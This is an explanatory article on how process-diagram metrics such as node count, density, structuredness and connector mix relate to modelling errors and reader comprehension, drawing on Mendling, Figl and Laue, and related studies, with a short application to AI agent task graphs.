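# How size, branching, nesting and labels affect whether people understand process diagrams and AI task graphs

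## Process diagrams, task graphs and the metrics that describe them

A process diagram shows the tasks in a procedure, the order in which people or machines carry them out, and the conditions under which tasks are skipped or repeated. Companies draw such diagrams to document how they work, to redesign it, and to explain to programmers what software has to do. The research literature usually calls them process models. People make mistakes when drawing them, and readers misunderstand even correct ones. Since about 2006, researchers have tested whether these two problems correlate with countable features of the diagram, such as the number of boxes or of arrows between them. In 2010, three of these researchers condensed the findings into the Seven Process Modeling Guidelines. The question now also matters for AI agents that write plans as graphs, because a person may have to check a plan before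 the agent acts.

### Tasks, connectors and deadlock

A diagram for making a pancake begins with the event "somebody wants a pancake". An event is a node that stands for a state of affairs. An arc (an arrow) leads from it to the task "mix the batter". The path then splits into two branches, because the batter can rest while the pan heats. The branches meet again before the frying, which needs both. The next task is "fry for a minute", followed by a choice. If the pancake is still pale, an arc leads back to the frying task, which makes a loop. If it is brown, the path continues to the toppings, which can be sugar, lemon or both. The diagram ends with the event "the pancake is on the plate".

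Connectors are the nodes where paths split or join, and they come in three types. An AND-split starts all of its branches, and an AND-join lets nothing past until every branch has finished; the resting and the heating need this pair. An XOR-split starts exactly one branch, as in the choice between pale and brown, and an XOR-join lets through whichever branch arrives. An OR-split starts one or more branches, which suits the toppings, and the OR-join behind it waits only for the branches that started. The OR-join is awkward because whether it should keep waiting depends on the state of everything upstream. Specialists debated its exact meaning for more than a decade, according to *Metrics for Process Models* (Mendling, 2008), which defines most of the measures below.

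Tasks, events and connectors all count as elements. The pancake diagram has 14 elements (six tasks, two events and six connectors) and 16 arcs.

Suppose the author mistakenly closes the toppings with an AND-join. A diner who wants only sugar never gets the pancake, because the AND-join also waits for the lemon, which nobody has started on. This is called a deadlock. The opposite mistake is to put an XOR-join after the resting and the heating. The cook would then start frying twice, once when the pan is hot and once when the batter has rested.

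Two notations recur in the studies, the Event-driven Process Chain (EPC) and the Business Process Modeling Notation (BPMN). An institute in Saarbrücken and the software company SAP developed the EPC in the 1990s, in a project to document the processes in SAP's business software. In an EPC, events and tasks have to alternate, and an XOR- or OR-split may not directly follow an event, because an event does not involve a decision. BPMN has much the same connectors, called gateways, but does not require an event between tasks. This difference matters when setting a safe number of nodes. Redrawing the pancake diagram as an EPC, for example, would add several events but no tasks.

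An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works toward a goal through a series of actions. Some agents first write their plan as a task graph, in which an arc from task A to task B means that B cannot start until A is finished. For a report on a town's bus service, an agent might plan one task to fetch the timetables and another to fetch passengers' complaints, with arcs from both to "compare them" and from there to "write the report". The graph has no connectors, but a task with two incoming arcs waits for both preceding tasks, as at an AND-join, and when a task has two outgoing arcs, both successors can run after it, as at an AND-split. A plain task graph cannot express a choice, and any loop in it is a deadlock, because every task on the loop waits for the one before it. Node count, arc count and density apply to task graphs unchanged, but metrics that depend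 on the mix of connector types lose most of their meaning.

### Errors, comprehension scores and perceived difficulty

Studies of "good" and "bad" diagrams measure different things, and a result for one of them need not hold for another.

Formal errors are faults in the control flow that software can find without knowing what any task means. *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics*, by Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst, uses soundness as its criterion for EPCs. Roughly, a diagram is sound if every start event can take part in some run, a run can still reach a proper end from any point, and no run halts anywhere else. A diagram that fails any of these conditions has a formal error, and deadlock is the standard case. The check does not cover content, so a diagram in which a bank pays out a loan before assessing the risk could still be sound.

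To measure comprehension, an experimenter gives readers a diagram, asks questions about its behavior and counts the correct answers. Figl and Laue (2011), in *Cognitive Complexity in Business Process Modeling*, gave 199 business students four diagrams of 21 tasks each, with eight statements per diagram to mark as right, wrong or "I don't know". Each statement was about whether one task comes before another, can run at the same time as it, excludes it or can run more often than it. The students answered correctly on 85 percent of the statements about order, 83 percent of those about concurrency, 71 percent of those about repetition and 70 percent of those about exclusion. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but they are a reason for caution when comparing scores across experiments, because an experimenter who asks mostly about order may well get a better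 score from the same diagram.

Figl and Laue asked students to rate perceived difficulty from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), and the ratings did not match the students' scores. The students did as badly on exclusion as on repetition, yet they rated exclusion at 3.19, about the same as concurrency at 3.20, and only repetition as noticeably harder, at 3.58. A reader can misunderstand a diagram and still feel quite comfortable with it, which is a problem when the reader is checking a diagram or plan for faults before it is used.

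Mendling links errors to comprehension by assuming that people have limited mental capacity, so they are likely to make mistakes when drawing a diagram that is hard to understand. This is plausible, but studies of formal errors cannot confirm it by themselves because they examine finished diagrams, not the people who drew them.

### A loan request in 27 nodes

In this literature, a metric is a number computed from the diagram alone. Mendling calculates his metrics for a loan request diagram from Nüttgens and Rump. In the diagram, a bank records the request and assesses the risk. If the risk assessment is negative, the bank checks the client, then either rejects the request or, if the result is good, assesses the risk again with the client's standing taken into account. Once the risk assessment is positive, the bank sets up a contract, and for a new client it also analyzes the requirements.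 Finally, it signs the contract and offers further products, a step detailed in a separate diagram.

The diagram has 27 nodes and 29 arcs. Eight of the nodes are tasks (counting the offer of further products as one), 11 are events and 8 are connectors, so fewer than a third of the nodes represent work that somebody does.

The table gives Mendling's metrics, their values for this diagram, and whether he expected a higher value to go with more or fewer formal errors. Six of the metrics (size, separability, sequentiality, structuredness, cyclicity and token split) also appear in Mendling and Neumann's *Error Metrics for Business Process Models*.

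| Metric | Formula | Loan request | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node count, N | number of elements | 27 | more |
| Arc count, A | number of arcs | 29 | more |
| Diameter | length of the longest path from a start to an end | 14 | more |
| Density | A / (N(N − 1)) | 0.041 | more |
| Connectivity | A / N | 1.074 | more |
| Average connector degree | mean number of arcs at a connector | 3 | more |
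| Maximum connector degree | number of arcs at the busiest connector | 3 | more |
| Separability | cut-vertices / (N − 2) | 11/25 = 0.440 | fewer |
| Sequentiality | arcs between two non-connectors / A | 10/29 = 0.345 | fewer |
| Structuredness | 1 − N′/N, where N′ is the node count after reduction | 1 − 12/27 = 0.556 | fewer |
| Nesting depth | greatest number of open splits around any node | 1 | more |
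| Connector mismatch | for each type, the gap between branches at splits and branches at joins; then the sum | 8 | more |
| Connector heterogeneity | −Σ p log₃ p, where p is the share of each connector type | 0.819 | more |
| Cyclicity | nodes on a loop / N | 7/27 = 0.259 | more |
| Token split | Σ (n − 1) over AND- and OR-splits with n outgoing arcs | 2 | more |
| Control-flow complexity | Σ over splits: 1 for AND, n for XOR, 2ⁿ − 1 for OR | 8 | more |

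Density is the metric most likely to mislead. The number of possible arcs grows with the square of N, but real diagrams of any size have about one arc per node. Density is therefore close to 1/N, and a large diagram is nearly always less dense than a small one. Mendling compares two diagrams of similar structure, one with 18 nodes, 17 arcs and a density of 0.056, and the other with 8 nodes, 7 arcs and a density of 0.125. Their connectivity is similar (0.94 and 0.88), and the connector degree is 3 in both. For the loan request, Mendling prints a density of 0.040. His formula gives 29/(27 × 26), which is 0.041; dividing by 27 × 27 instead gives the printed value.

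Separability and sequentiality both measure how far a diagram resembles a plain row of tasks. Separability is based on cut-vertices, which are nodes whose removal breaks the diagram into unconnected pieces. "Record loan request" is one, because removing it disconnects the start event from the rest. In a diagram with no connectors, every node between the first and the last is a cut-vertex and both ratios equal 1. A chain of tasks inside a branch raises sequentiality but not separability, because the parallel branch still holds the diagram together when a node in the chain is removed. Mendling gives two ten-node examples that both have a sequentiality of 0.40, while separability is 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other. Two long rows of tasks side by side would have very low separability, though few people would find them hard to read.

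A diagram is structured if every split is closed by a join of the same type, as an opening bracket is closed by a matching one. Structuredness measures how close a diagram comes to this ideal by reducing it step by step. The reduction deletes each node that only passes the flow from one arc to the next, replaces each matching split-and-join block with a single arc, and repeats until no more changes are possible. A fully structured diagram shrinks to a start and an end, and Mendling then sets the value to 1. In the loan request, the reduction removes the 8 intermediate events and 7 tasks, then stops because the connectors form no matching blocks. The eight connectors, the start event and three end nodes remain, which gives 1 − 12/27 = 0.556. (Both Mendling and Mendling and colleagues print the calculation as 1 − 15/27, which uses the number of deleted nodes instead of remaining nodes and would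 give 0.444. Their stated result is correct.) The metric is very sensitive to small violations. When Mendling adds one cross-link to a fully structured diagram, a single arc with the two XOR connectors it needs, structuredness falls from 1 to 0.5.

In a structured diagram, nesting depth is the number of split-and-join blocks around the most deeply nested node. For other diagrams, Mendling counts forward from the start, adding one after each split and subtracting one at each join, and keeps the highest count that any path gives each node. He then does the same backward from the ends. A node's depth is the smaller of its two counts, and the diagram's depth is that of its deepest node. The loan request has a depth of only 1 despite its eight connectors, because a split that no join closes raises the forward count but not the backward count. A low depth can therefore mean either that a diagram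 is simple or that its splits and joins don't pair up.

The last group of metrics concerns how connectors affect a run. Jorge Cardoso's control-flow complexity adds up the number of states that can follow each split. An AND-split has one possible outcome, because all branches run. An XOR-split with n branches has n, and an OR-split has 2ⁿ − 1, one for every selection of branches except the empty one. The pancake diagram, with one two-way split of each type, scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. *Process control flow complexity metric* (2006) argues that as the structure grows more complex, analysts lose track of how one activity affects another, and their changes have unexpected results. The formula's proportions are open to doubt. A ten-way AND-split adds 1 while a ten-way OR-split adds 1,023, and Mendling objects that diagrams of the same shape can differ greatly on this metric yet be equally easy to understand.

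Token split counts the additional threads of work that AND- and OR-splits can start. Connector mismatch is zero when splits and joins of each type balance. Mendling's formula for mismatch, read literally, counts every arc at a connector and would give 12 for the loan request, but the 8 in his table comes from counting only the branches.

That table also has its AND-split and AND-join rows swapped. It lists no AND-splits and two AND-joins, but Mendling's description of the diagram includes an AND-split, which leads to the signing of the contract and to the offer of further products. Counting the arcs confirms the swap. Every arc leaves exactly one node. The start event, the eight intermediate events and the seven ordinary tasks send out one arc each, 16 in all, and the end nodes send out none, so the other 13 arcs must leave the eight connectors. Each connector has three arcs, of which a split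 sends out two and a join one, so 13 outgoing arcs require five splits and three joins. The printed table has three splits and five joins, and swapping the AND rows gives five and three. The printed token split of 2 and control-flow complexity of 8 (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) also match two AND-splits and three XOR-splits, all two-way. Without any AND-splits, these values would be 0 and 6.

### Why large diagrams should be hard to read

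Figl and Laue start from cognitive load theory, which holds that comprehension suffers when a person has to keep more in mind at once than working memory can hold. A long row of tasks need not exceed this limit, since the reader can take the tasks one by one. Splits and joins, however, have to be read together. To know what an AND-join is waiting for, a reader has to find the split that opened its branches, remember its type, and keep track of every other split still open in between. In a larger diagram, a split and its join can be farther apart, with other blocks between them. People who draw diagrams face the same load. Mendling and Neumann, drawing on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human rationality, expect them to lose track of the connections in a large diagram and make mistakes they would not make in a small one.

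Figl and Laue tested the part of this explanation that concerns nesting. They divided each diagram into blocks with one entry and one exit, arranged the blocks in a tree by nesting, and measured how far apart two tasks were in the tree. As this distance grew, the share of correct answers fell (a correlation of −0.37) and the students found the questions harder (a correlation of 0.61 in absolute size). Scores fell from 80 percent at distance 1 to 65 percent at distance 5 but were back at 80 percent at distance 7, though only two questions were at that distance. Figl and Laue suspect that cut-vertices, which are common between distant tasks, served as landmarks for readers there. But when they tested cut-vertices directly, students scored 80 percent with them and 76 percent without, a difference too small to rule out chance. Every diagram had 21 tasks, so the experiment could not test the effect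 of size.

One of their questions shows how a distant part of a diagram can cause people to misread a simple part. Students had to say whether two tasks directly behind an XOR-split, as close together in the tree as tasks can be, could both occur in the same run. They could, because the whole block lay inside a loop and could run more than once, but 76 percent of the students answered no.

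## Size and formal errors in 2,003 industrial process diagrams

If people lose track of large diagrams while drawing them, large diagrams should contain more formal errors than small ones. To test this, researchers need software that can find the errors and many diagrams from real companies, which seldom publish them. The first large test used a collection from SAP that was at least partly public.

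### 34 faulty diagrams in the SAP reference model

The SAP reference model uses EPCs to show the business processes that SAP's software supports. SAP intended it as a blueprint for companies installing the software. The version that researchers tested, from 2000, contains 9,844 sub-models, but only 604 are process diagrams with at least one start event and one task. *Faulty EPCs in the SAP Reference Model* (Mendling, Moser and colleagues) published the first count of errors in these 604 diagrams. *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model* (Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues, 2007) then tested whether a diagram's size and complexity predict errors.

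To check the diagrams, a program first translated each EPC into YAWL, a workflow language with a precisely defined meaning. It turned tasks into YAWL tasks and connectors into dummy tasks that only split or join paths. It dropped events, because an arc between two YAWL tasks already represents a state. The program also put an OR-split before multiple start events and an OR-join after multiple end events. Any combination of starts and ends was therefore permitted, even if the modeler intended only a few. A second program, WofYAWL, then converted the result into a Petri net, a mathematical model in which tokens move through a graph, and searched for parts that no proper run could use.

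WofYAWL found errors in 34 of the 604 diagrams, or 5.6 percent. One of the faulty diagrams describes how a company creates a quality certificate. An AND-split starts two paths that meet again at an XOR-join, so two threads arrive where there should be one. The same mistake causes the cook in the pancake example to fry twice. Software can find the mismatch, but only somebody who knows the process can tell whether the split or the join is wrong.

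The 34 are a lower bound because WofYAWL applies a lenient test, relaxed soundness. A diagram passes if every part of it is used in at least one run that ends properly, even if other runs get stuck. Suppose two clerks decide on an insurance claim at the same time, and the diagram has one AND-join for two approvals and another for two refusals. The process ends properly if both clerks approve or both refuse, and these runs together use every part of the diagram, so it passes. If the clerks disagree, neither AND-join can proceed and the claim is stuck. Mendling and colleagues chose the lenient test because people often draw only the expected behavior in an EPC and leave out the exceptions.

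They also looked at the 29 branches of the reference model, such as payroll and treasury, and observed that branches with more than 10 percent faulty diagrams tend to have larger diagrams. Their example is real estate management, which averages 27.0 arcs per diagram against 20.8 overall, but its error rate of 16.7 percent comes from one faulty diagram out of six. Plant maintenance and quality management don't fit the pattern. Both average 37.8 arcs, the most of any branch with more than one diagram, and WofYAWL found errors in 1 of 35 plant maintenance diagrams and 1 of 20 quality management diagrams.

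### A stricter check on four collections

The larger study, by Mendling and colleagues, tested 2,003 practitioner-drawn EPCs for full soundness, which also rules out the stuck insurance claim. One program, xoEPC, simplified each diagram step by step and recorded the errors it found. It could not fully simplify 156 diagrams, so a second program, ProM, checked every state they could reach.

| Collection | Diagrams | Faulty | Error rate |
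|---|---|---|---|
| SAP reference model | 604 | 126 | 20.9% |
| German service-sector project | 381 | 37 | 9.7% |
| Austrian financial-industry project | 935 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| All | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7% |

The SAP reference model is one of the four collections, so the larger study does not independently confirm the earlier one. It supplied 30 percent of the diagrams and 59 percent of the faulty ones. The table also shows that the stricter check found 126 faulty SAP diagrams, nearly four times as many as the lenient check, which gave only a lower bound.

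The differences in error rate between collections are hard to explain by size. According to the earlier study's averages, an SAP diagram has 11.5 events, 4.0 tasks and 5.2 connectors, or 20.7 nodes. The mean for all 2,003 diagrams is also 20.7, so the diagrams from the other three collections must be about as large on average. Yet their combined error rate is 6.4 percent, less than a third of SAP's. SAP's diagrams have fewer tasks and more connectors than the others, which by subtraction average 6.8 tasks and 3.9 connectors. The SAP collection could still contain more very big diagrams, but the similar averages are a reason not to assume that node count is the cause. The Austrian diagrams, which have the lowest error rate, are also the most structured and have the highest sequentiality.

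In the whole sample, faulty diagrams are much larger on average than correct ones. The next table gives the means, the correlation of each metric with errors, and the coefficients of the regression function explained below. The correlations are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how diagrams rank on a metric with whether they have errors. A value of 0 means no relationship. Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst (2007) report the same means and correlations in *On the Correlation between Process Model Metrics and Errors*.

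| Metric | Mean, correct | Mean, faulty | Correlation with errors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 18.04 | 42.97 | 0.38 | – |
| Events | 9.06 | 22.17 | 0.38 | – |
| Tasks | 5.67 | 8.53 | 0.19 | – |
| Connectors | 3.30 | 12.26 | 0.43 | – |
| Arcs | 18.14 | 45.79 | 0.38 | – |
| Density | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.37 | – |
| Connectivity | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.28 | 4.008 |
| Connector mismatch | 2.54 | 9.71 | 0.42 | 0.094 |
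| Cyclicity | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 3.409 |
| Separability | 0.59 | 0.35 | −0.29 | −2.338 |
| Structuredness | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.36 | −9.957 |
| Connector heterogeneity | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 3.003 |
| Diameter | 10.63 | 18.25 | 0.30 | 0.064 |

Faulty diagrams have about 25 more nodes than correct ones, of which 13 are events, 9 are connectors and only 3 are tasks. Of all the metrics in the study, the number of tasks has the weakest correlation with errors, while the mix of connector types and the number of connectors have the strongest. Density is the only metric whose correlation with errors runs opposite to what Mendling and colleagues expected. They conclude that density mainly reflects the inverse of size. The correlation therefore does not mean that extra arcs prevent errors.

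### Computing an error probability

Correlations treat each metric separately, although large diagrams also tend to have more connectors and less structure. Logistic regression combines several metrics into one estimate. It multiplies each metric by a coefficient, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, negative scores give less and positive scores more. Each additional point multiplies the odds of an error by e, or about 2.72. The function for the 2,003 diagrams is

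s = 4.008 × connectivity + 0.094 × mismatch + 3.409 × cyclicity − 2.338 × separability − 9.957 × structuredness + 3.003 × heterogeneity + 0.064 × diameter

A diagram with the average values of the correct diagrams, which have 18 nodes on average, has a score of 3.81 + 0.24 + 0.03 − 1.38 − 8.96 + 0.66 + 0.68 = −4.92 and an error probability of 0.7 percent. A diagram with the average values of the faulty diagrams, which have 43 nodes on average, has a score of 4.21 + 0.91 + 0.24 − 0.82 − 6.97 + 2.25 + 1.17 = 0.99 and an error probability of 73 percent.

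The 25 additional nodes do not directly raise the score, because node count is not in the function. It was a candidate, but the stepwise procedure, which adds the most useful metric at each step, never selected it. Of the 5.91 points between the two scores, 1.99 come from lower structuredness and 1.59 from a more varied mix of connectors. Diameter, the metric in the function closest to size, contributes 0.49. The loan request from the previous section has only 27 nodes, but with a structuredness of 0.556 and all three connector types it scores 2.73, which gives an error probability of 94 percent. A small diagram can therefore have a higher predicted error probability than a much larger one that is better structured.

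Structuredness and connector heterogeneity are about equally important, since a change of one standard deviation moves the score by 1.10 points for structuredness and 1.05 for heterogeneity. Mendling and colleagues call structuredness the most important metric because its coefficient is the largest, but a coefficient depends on the scale of its metric, so that comparison is misleading. Structuredness varies little between diagrams, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.35 for heterogeneity.

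The researchers left 29 diagrams with syntax errors out of the regression. With a probability above 50 percent counted as a prediction of an error, the function classified 95.2 percent of the remaining 1,974 diagrams correctly. Labeling every diagram correct would already achieve 89.2 percent accuracy, so the results for faulty and correct diagrams separately are more informative. The function identified 155 of the 213 faulty diagrams and wrongly flagged only 37 of the 1,761 correct ones.

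A function usually fits the data used to build it better than new data, so the researchers also tested it on 113 EPCs from four German textbooks. (The paper also gives the number as 112, and its counts for the individual books add up to 115.) Twenty-five of these diagrams, more than a fifth, had formal errors, which is a little worrying in textbooks on the subject. The function found 16 of the 25 and raised two false alarms. Overall, it classified 102 diagrams correctly, or 90.3 percent, while labeling every diagram error-free would have been right for 77.9 percent. This is good evidence that the relationship holds outside the original collections, at least for EPCs from the same German-speaking modeling tradition.

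### Whether structure predicts errors better than counts

In the earlier SAP study, Mendling and colleagues tried to predict which 34 diagrams had errors, mostly from counts such as the numbers of arcs, tasks and each type of connector. Their fullest model classified 95.2 percent of the diagrams correctly, compared with 94.4 percent for calling them all correct, and identified only 8 of the 34 faulty ones. The models did better with extreme cases. One of the reduced models assigned an error probability of 94.5 percent to a faulty diagram with 107 nodes, but only 14.3 percent to the quality certificate diagram, which is also faulty. Cardoso's control-flow complexity had no measurable effect in these models. In the smallest model, each additional OR-join nearly doubled the odds of an error, while each additional start event lowered them slightly. The researchers suspect that many SAP diagrams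 list alternative triggers and join them immediately, which adds nodes without making the diagram harder to get right.

Nagelkerke's R² measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better a model fits than a baseline that ignores all the metrics. The count models scored between 0.266 and 0.326. Mendling and Neumann then built a model for the same SAP diagrams from size, separability and structuredness. It scored 0.853, which they call a considerable improvement over counts. As they had predicted, error probability rose with size and fell with separability and structuredness.

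The comparison may not be fair, however. The count models include a constant, a fixed number in the score that lets the baseline match the actual share of faulty diagrams. Without a constant, the usual baseline gives every diagram a 50 percent chance of an error, which is easy to beat when 94 percent of the diagrams are correct. The function for the 2,003 diagrams has no constant, and its R² drops from 0.901 to about 0.70 when recalculated against the actual share of faulty diagrams. Mendling and Neumann report no coefficients and do not mention whether their model has a constant. If it has none, the same recalculation lowers its R² from 0.853 to about 0.19, below that of any count model. The larger study is therefore the stronger evidence for the role of structure, and its function also worked on the textbook diagrams.

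Size predicts errors better in *An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* (Roy, Sajeev and colleagues, 2014), which examined BPMN diagrams from industrial projects in banking, insurance, healthcare and retail. Its model estimated the probability of an error from only node count and connectivity, and classified 97.6 percent of the cases correctly. As in the SAP study, that figure is impressive only if far fewer than 97.6 percent of the diagrams were correct. Unlike the EPC studies, this one counted syntax errors, such as nodes with missing connections, as well as faults in the control flow. Still, the results suggest that the link between size and errors is not limited to EPCs.

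### Where the limit of 50 elements comes from

A widely repeated rule is to break up any diagram with more than 50 elements. Column 2's *Process model comprehension*, a blog report from a 2009 conference, lists it among the Seven Process Modeling Guidelines. The threshold comes from the 2,003 diagrams, where error probability tends to exceed 50 percent above that size.

For each node count, Mendling and colleagues calculated the share of faulty diagrams among all diagrams at least that large. The share rises with the minimum size and passes 50 percent at 48 nodes. They repeated the calculation for other metrics and reached 50 percent at 62 arcs, 8 connectors, 22 events, 40 tasks, a token split of 7 and a connector mismatch of 9. For structuredness, where low values are bad, the 50 percent mark is at 0.8. They described these values as candidate thresholds.

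The 48-node group includes all larger diagrams, some with well over 100 nodes. More than half of the group is faulty, but if the error rate keeps rising with size, as the curve suggests, the rate at 48 or 50 nodes must be lower than the group's average. A diagram of that size may therefore have a less than even chance of being faulty, and the error rate need not jump at 50 nodes.

The figure is also compatible with an overall error rate of 10.7 percent, because most diagrams are much smaller. Only 215 diagrams are faulty, so a group in which more than half are faulty can't have more than 429 members, or about a fifth of the sample. Suppose 150 diagrams are above the limit and 80 of them (53 percent) are faulty. The other 1,853 would then include the remaining 135 faulty diagrams, an error rate of 7 percent. Many faulty diagrams must also be below the limit, because the average faulty diagram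 has 43 nodes.

The 50-node limit counts EPC nodes, most of which are not tasks. With the average mix in the sample, 50 nodes are about 25 events, 14 tasks and 10 connectors. BPMN needs fewer events, so a 50-node BPMN diagram can include considerably more tasks.

Another weakness of the 50 percent mark is that it depends on how common errors are in the sample. A more lenient check would count fewer of the same diagrams as faulty, which would move the mark to a larger size. *Thresholds for error probability measures of business process models* (Mendling, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2012) avoids this problem by adapting ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curves.

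An ROC curve plots, for every possible limit on a metric, the percentage of faulty diagrams that exceed the limit (hits) against the percentage of correct diagrams that exceed it (false alarms). A very low limit on size catches nearly all the faulty diagrams but also flags most of the correct ones, and raising it reduces the false alarms but misses more faulty diagrams. A good limit gives many hits and few false alarms. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the regression function above flagged 73 percent of the faulty diagrams and 2 percent of the correct ones, which gives one point on such a curve. Each percentage refers only to its own group, so doubling the number of faulty diagrams in the sample would not in itself change the curve.

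The 2012 study derived its thresholds from about 2,000 diagrams and validated them on 429 EPCs from an Australian financial institution. It then used the significant thresholds to add numbers to the existing modeling guidelines. Even a well-chosen threshold is a compromise, and the right one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The limit should be lower if splitting up a correct diagram does little harm and missing a deadlock does a lot.

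### From authors' errors to readers' mistakes

All these studies count errors that people left in diagrams they drew. None measured what readers misunderstood or failed to notice. Applying the 50-element limit to readers therefore assumes that whatever makes a diagram hard to draw correctly also makes it hard to read.

This assumption is somewhat reasonable, since an author has to read a diagram to extend it, and an error in a finished diagram is one that its author overlooked. But a larger diagram also offers more opportunities for error, even if its parts are no harder to understand. Suppose every node carried the same small risk of error, set so that a diagram of average size, with 20.7 nodes, had the overall error rate of 10.7 percent. A diagram with 48 nodes would then be faulty 23 percent of the time, and one with 100 nodes 42 percent of the time. The observed rates for large diagrams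 are higher, so the added opportunities for error are probably not the whole explanation, but they could be a substantial part of it. Errors that arise this way are weak evidence about comprehension, because readers have more to check in a large diagram but won't necessarily find any given question about it harder.

Drawing a correct diagram and understanding one also take different skills. An author who knows a bank's loan process perfectly may still choose the wrong type of join. A reader may then understand the faulty diagram exactly as its author intended and never notice the deadlock. A reader may also misread a diagram that has no errors, as most of Figl and Laue's students did when they overlooked a loop.

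Much less evidence comes directly from readers. In *A User Evaluation of Automated Process Discovery Algorithms*, Maggi, Marrella and colleagues (2018) asked 18 employees of a software company to rate three BPMN diagrams of their own work. Algorithms had generated the diagrams from a year of company records, which covered 5,551 cases and 29 activities. The diagrams had 84, 33 and 28 elements. The mean ratings, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), were as follows.

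| Question | 84 elements | 33 elements | 28 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easy is the diagram to understand? | 3.28 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| How easy is it to follow one path to the end? | 3.61 | 5.11 | 5.39 |
| How easy is it to tell the paths apart? | 3.33 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| Do you recognize processes you work with? | 4.11 | 4.89 | 5.28 |
| How useful is it for improving the process? | 3.44 | 4.17 | 5.22 |

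(For the largest diagram, the paper gives the third rating as 3.33 in the text and 3.22 in a table.)

The largest diagram came last on every question. Its difference from the other two was statistically significant, but the two smaller diagrams did not differ significantly from each other. Maggi and colleagues find the result unsurprising because 84 elements is far above the thresholds from the error studies. This assumes that thresholds based on errors made by people drawing diagrams also apply to people reading them, which needs testing.

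Their comparison can't test it properly because the diagrams differed in more than size. A different algorithm produced each one, and the three did not allow the same behavior. The largest was also the least dense, at 0.015 against 0.045 and 0.053, as one would expect from its size. The researchers had removed redundant elements from it by hand to make it more readable, so the employees may have seen fewer than the algorithm's original 84 elements. Any of the low ratings could reflect the structure the algorithm produced as much as the number of elements. With only one diagram above 50 elements and two well below, the study also can't show where difficulty begins.

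The employees rated how easy the diagrams felt, but nobody tested whether they understood them. Figl and Laue's results with students show that perceived ease and understanding can differ widely. In a workshop after the survey, the employees did notice that the 28-element diagram, which they considered closest to their everyday work, had two peculiar paths that led from start to end without passing through any task.

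## Connectors and density: twelve diagrams read by 73 students

In *What makes process models understandable?*, Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso (2007) tested readers' understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers, and compared the scores with the diagrams' metrics. *A study into the factors that influence the understandability of business process models* (Reijers and Mendling, 2011) extended the analysis.

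The researchers used four real diagrams in three variants each, for a total of twelve. All twelve had 25 tasks, so differences in score could not come from the number of tasks. The researchers replaced the task names with letters, because someone who knows how a bank works might otherwise answer from experience. Melcher and Seese (2008), who reviewed the experiment in *Towards Validating Prediction Systems for Process Understandability* before running their own, describe the notation as a simplified EPC without events.

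The readers were 73 students who had taken courses on process modeling. For each diagram they answered eight closed questions about order, exclusiveness, concurrency and repetition, and one open question about possible errors. Each correct answer earned a point, so scores ran from 0 to 9. The students also rated how difficult they found each diagram. The researchers obtained 847 of the 876 possible evaluations (73 students times twelve diagrams), or about 70 per diagram.

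### One changed connector in model L

In model L, one of the twelve, the researchers had changed a single connector to XOR, so one path could be reached only through a loop. The pancake diagram would have the same problem if the diner picked one topping at an XOR-split and could then go back for another. Sugar and lemon could still end up on the same pancake, but only after a second pass through the split. A reader who looks only at the XOR-split will conclude that the two toppings exclude each other.

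The mean score for model L was 5.5, compared with 6.8 to 7.4 for the others. Figl and Laue point out the resemblance to the loop that most of their students overlooked.

Changing a connector's type does not change the number of nodes or how they are connected, so node count, density and connector degree do not reflect the change that made model L hard. Connector mismatch and control-flow complexity do depend on connector types, but neither measures whether a connector lies inside a loop, which is what the readers missed.

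### Two correlations from twelve diagrams

Only two of the 20 metrics in the 2007 study correlated significantly with the score: average connector degree (−0.674) and density (−0.618). Students did worse when the connectors had more arcs and when the diagram was more densely linked.

The result for density seems to contradict the one from the industrial diagrams, where denser diagrams had fewer errors, but density there mostly reflected size. With the number of tasks held constant, density comes much closer to measuring how heavily connected a diagram is.

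Density also measures nearly the same thing as connector degree. A diagram with 25 tasks, 10 connectors, no events, one first task and one last task has 39 arcs and a density of 0.033 if its connectors have 3 arcs on average. If they have 4 on average, it has 44 arcs and a density of 0.037. With the numbers of tasks and connectors fixed, density rises linearly with average connector degree. The twelve diagrams could differ in their number of connectors, so the match may not be exact, but the two correlations are probably closer to one finding than to two.

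Either way, the evidence is thin. The study's 847 evaluations cover only twelve diagrams, so a correlation between a diagram's density and its mean score has only twelve data points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.16 to −0.90 for connector degree and from −0.07 to −0.88 for density, so the true relationship could be very strong or very weak.

The researchers also tested 20 metrics, so about one would be expected to pass a 5 percent significance test by luck even if none were related to comprehension. If the metrics were independent of each other, two or more would pass by luck about a quarter of the time. They aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. The two correlations have p-values of about 0.016 and 0.03, and neither would pass the standard correction for 20 tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025.

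Model L adds to the problem. The other eleven mean scores lie within 0.6 points of each other, so model L accounts for well over half of the variance between the twelve diagrams. Any metric on which model L has an extreme value will correlate with the score, even if what it measures didn't cause the students' mistakes.

The researchers then combined metrics in linear regressions and compared 63 of them. That is the number of ways to choose one or more metrics out of six, so they apparently tried every combination of six candidates. A regression with one metric had an adjusted R² of 45 percent, and one with five metrics reached 79 percent. R² is the share of the variance in mean scores that a regression accounts for, and the adjustment corrects it for the number of metrics used. (The 45 percent may be unadjusted. It equals the square of −0.674, and adjusting that for twelve data points gives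 40 percent.)

Part of the 79 percent may be due to chance, because five metrics have a lot of freedom to fit twelve points. Five columns of random numbers would account for 45 percent of the variance on average before the adjustment. The adjustment corrects for this when the regression is chosen in advance, but it does not correct for picking the best of 63 regressions. Only a test on new diagrams could show how much of the fit was due to chance.

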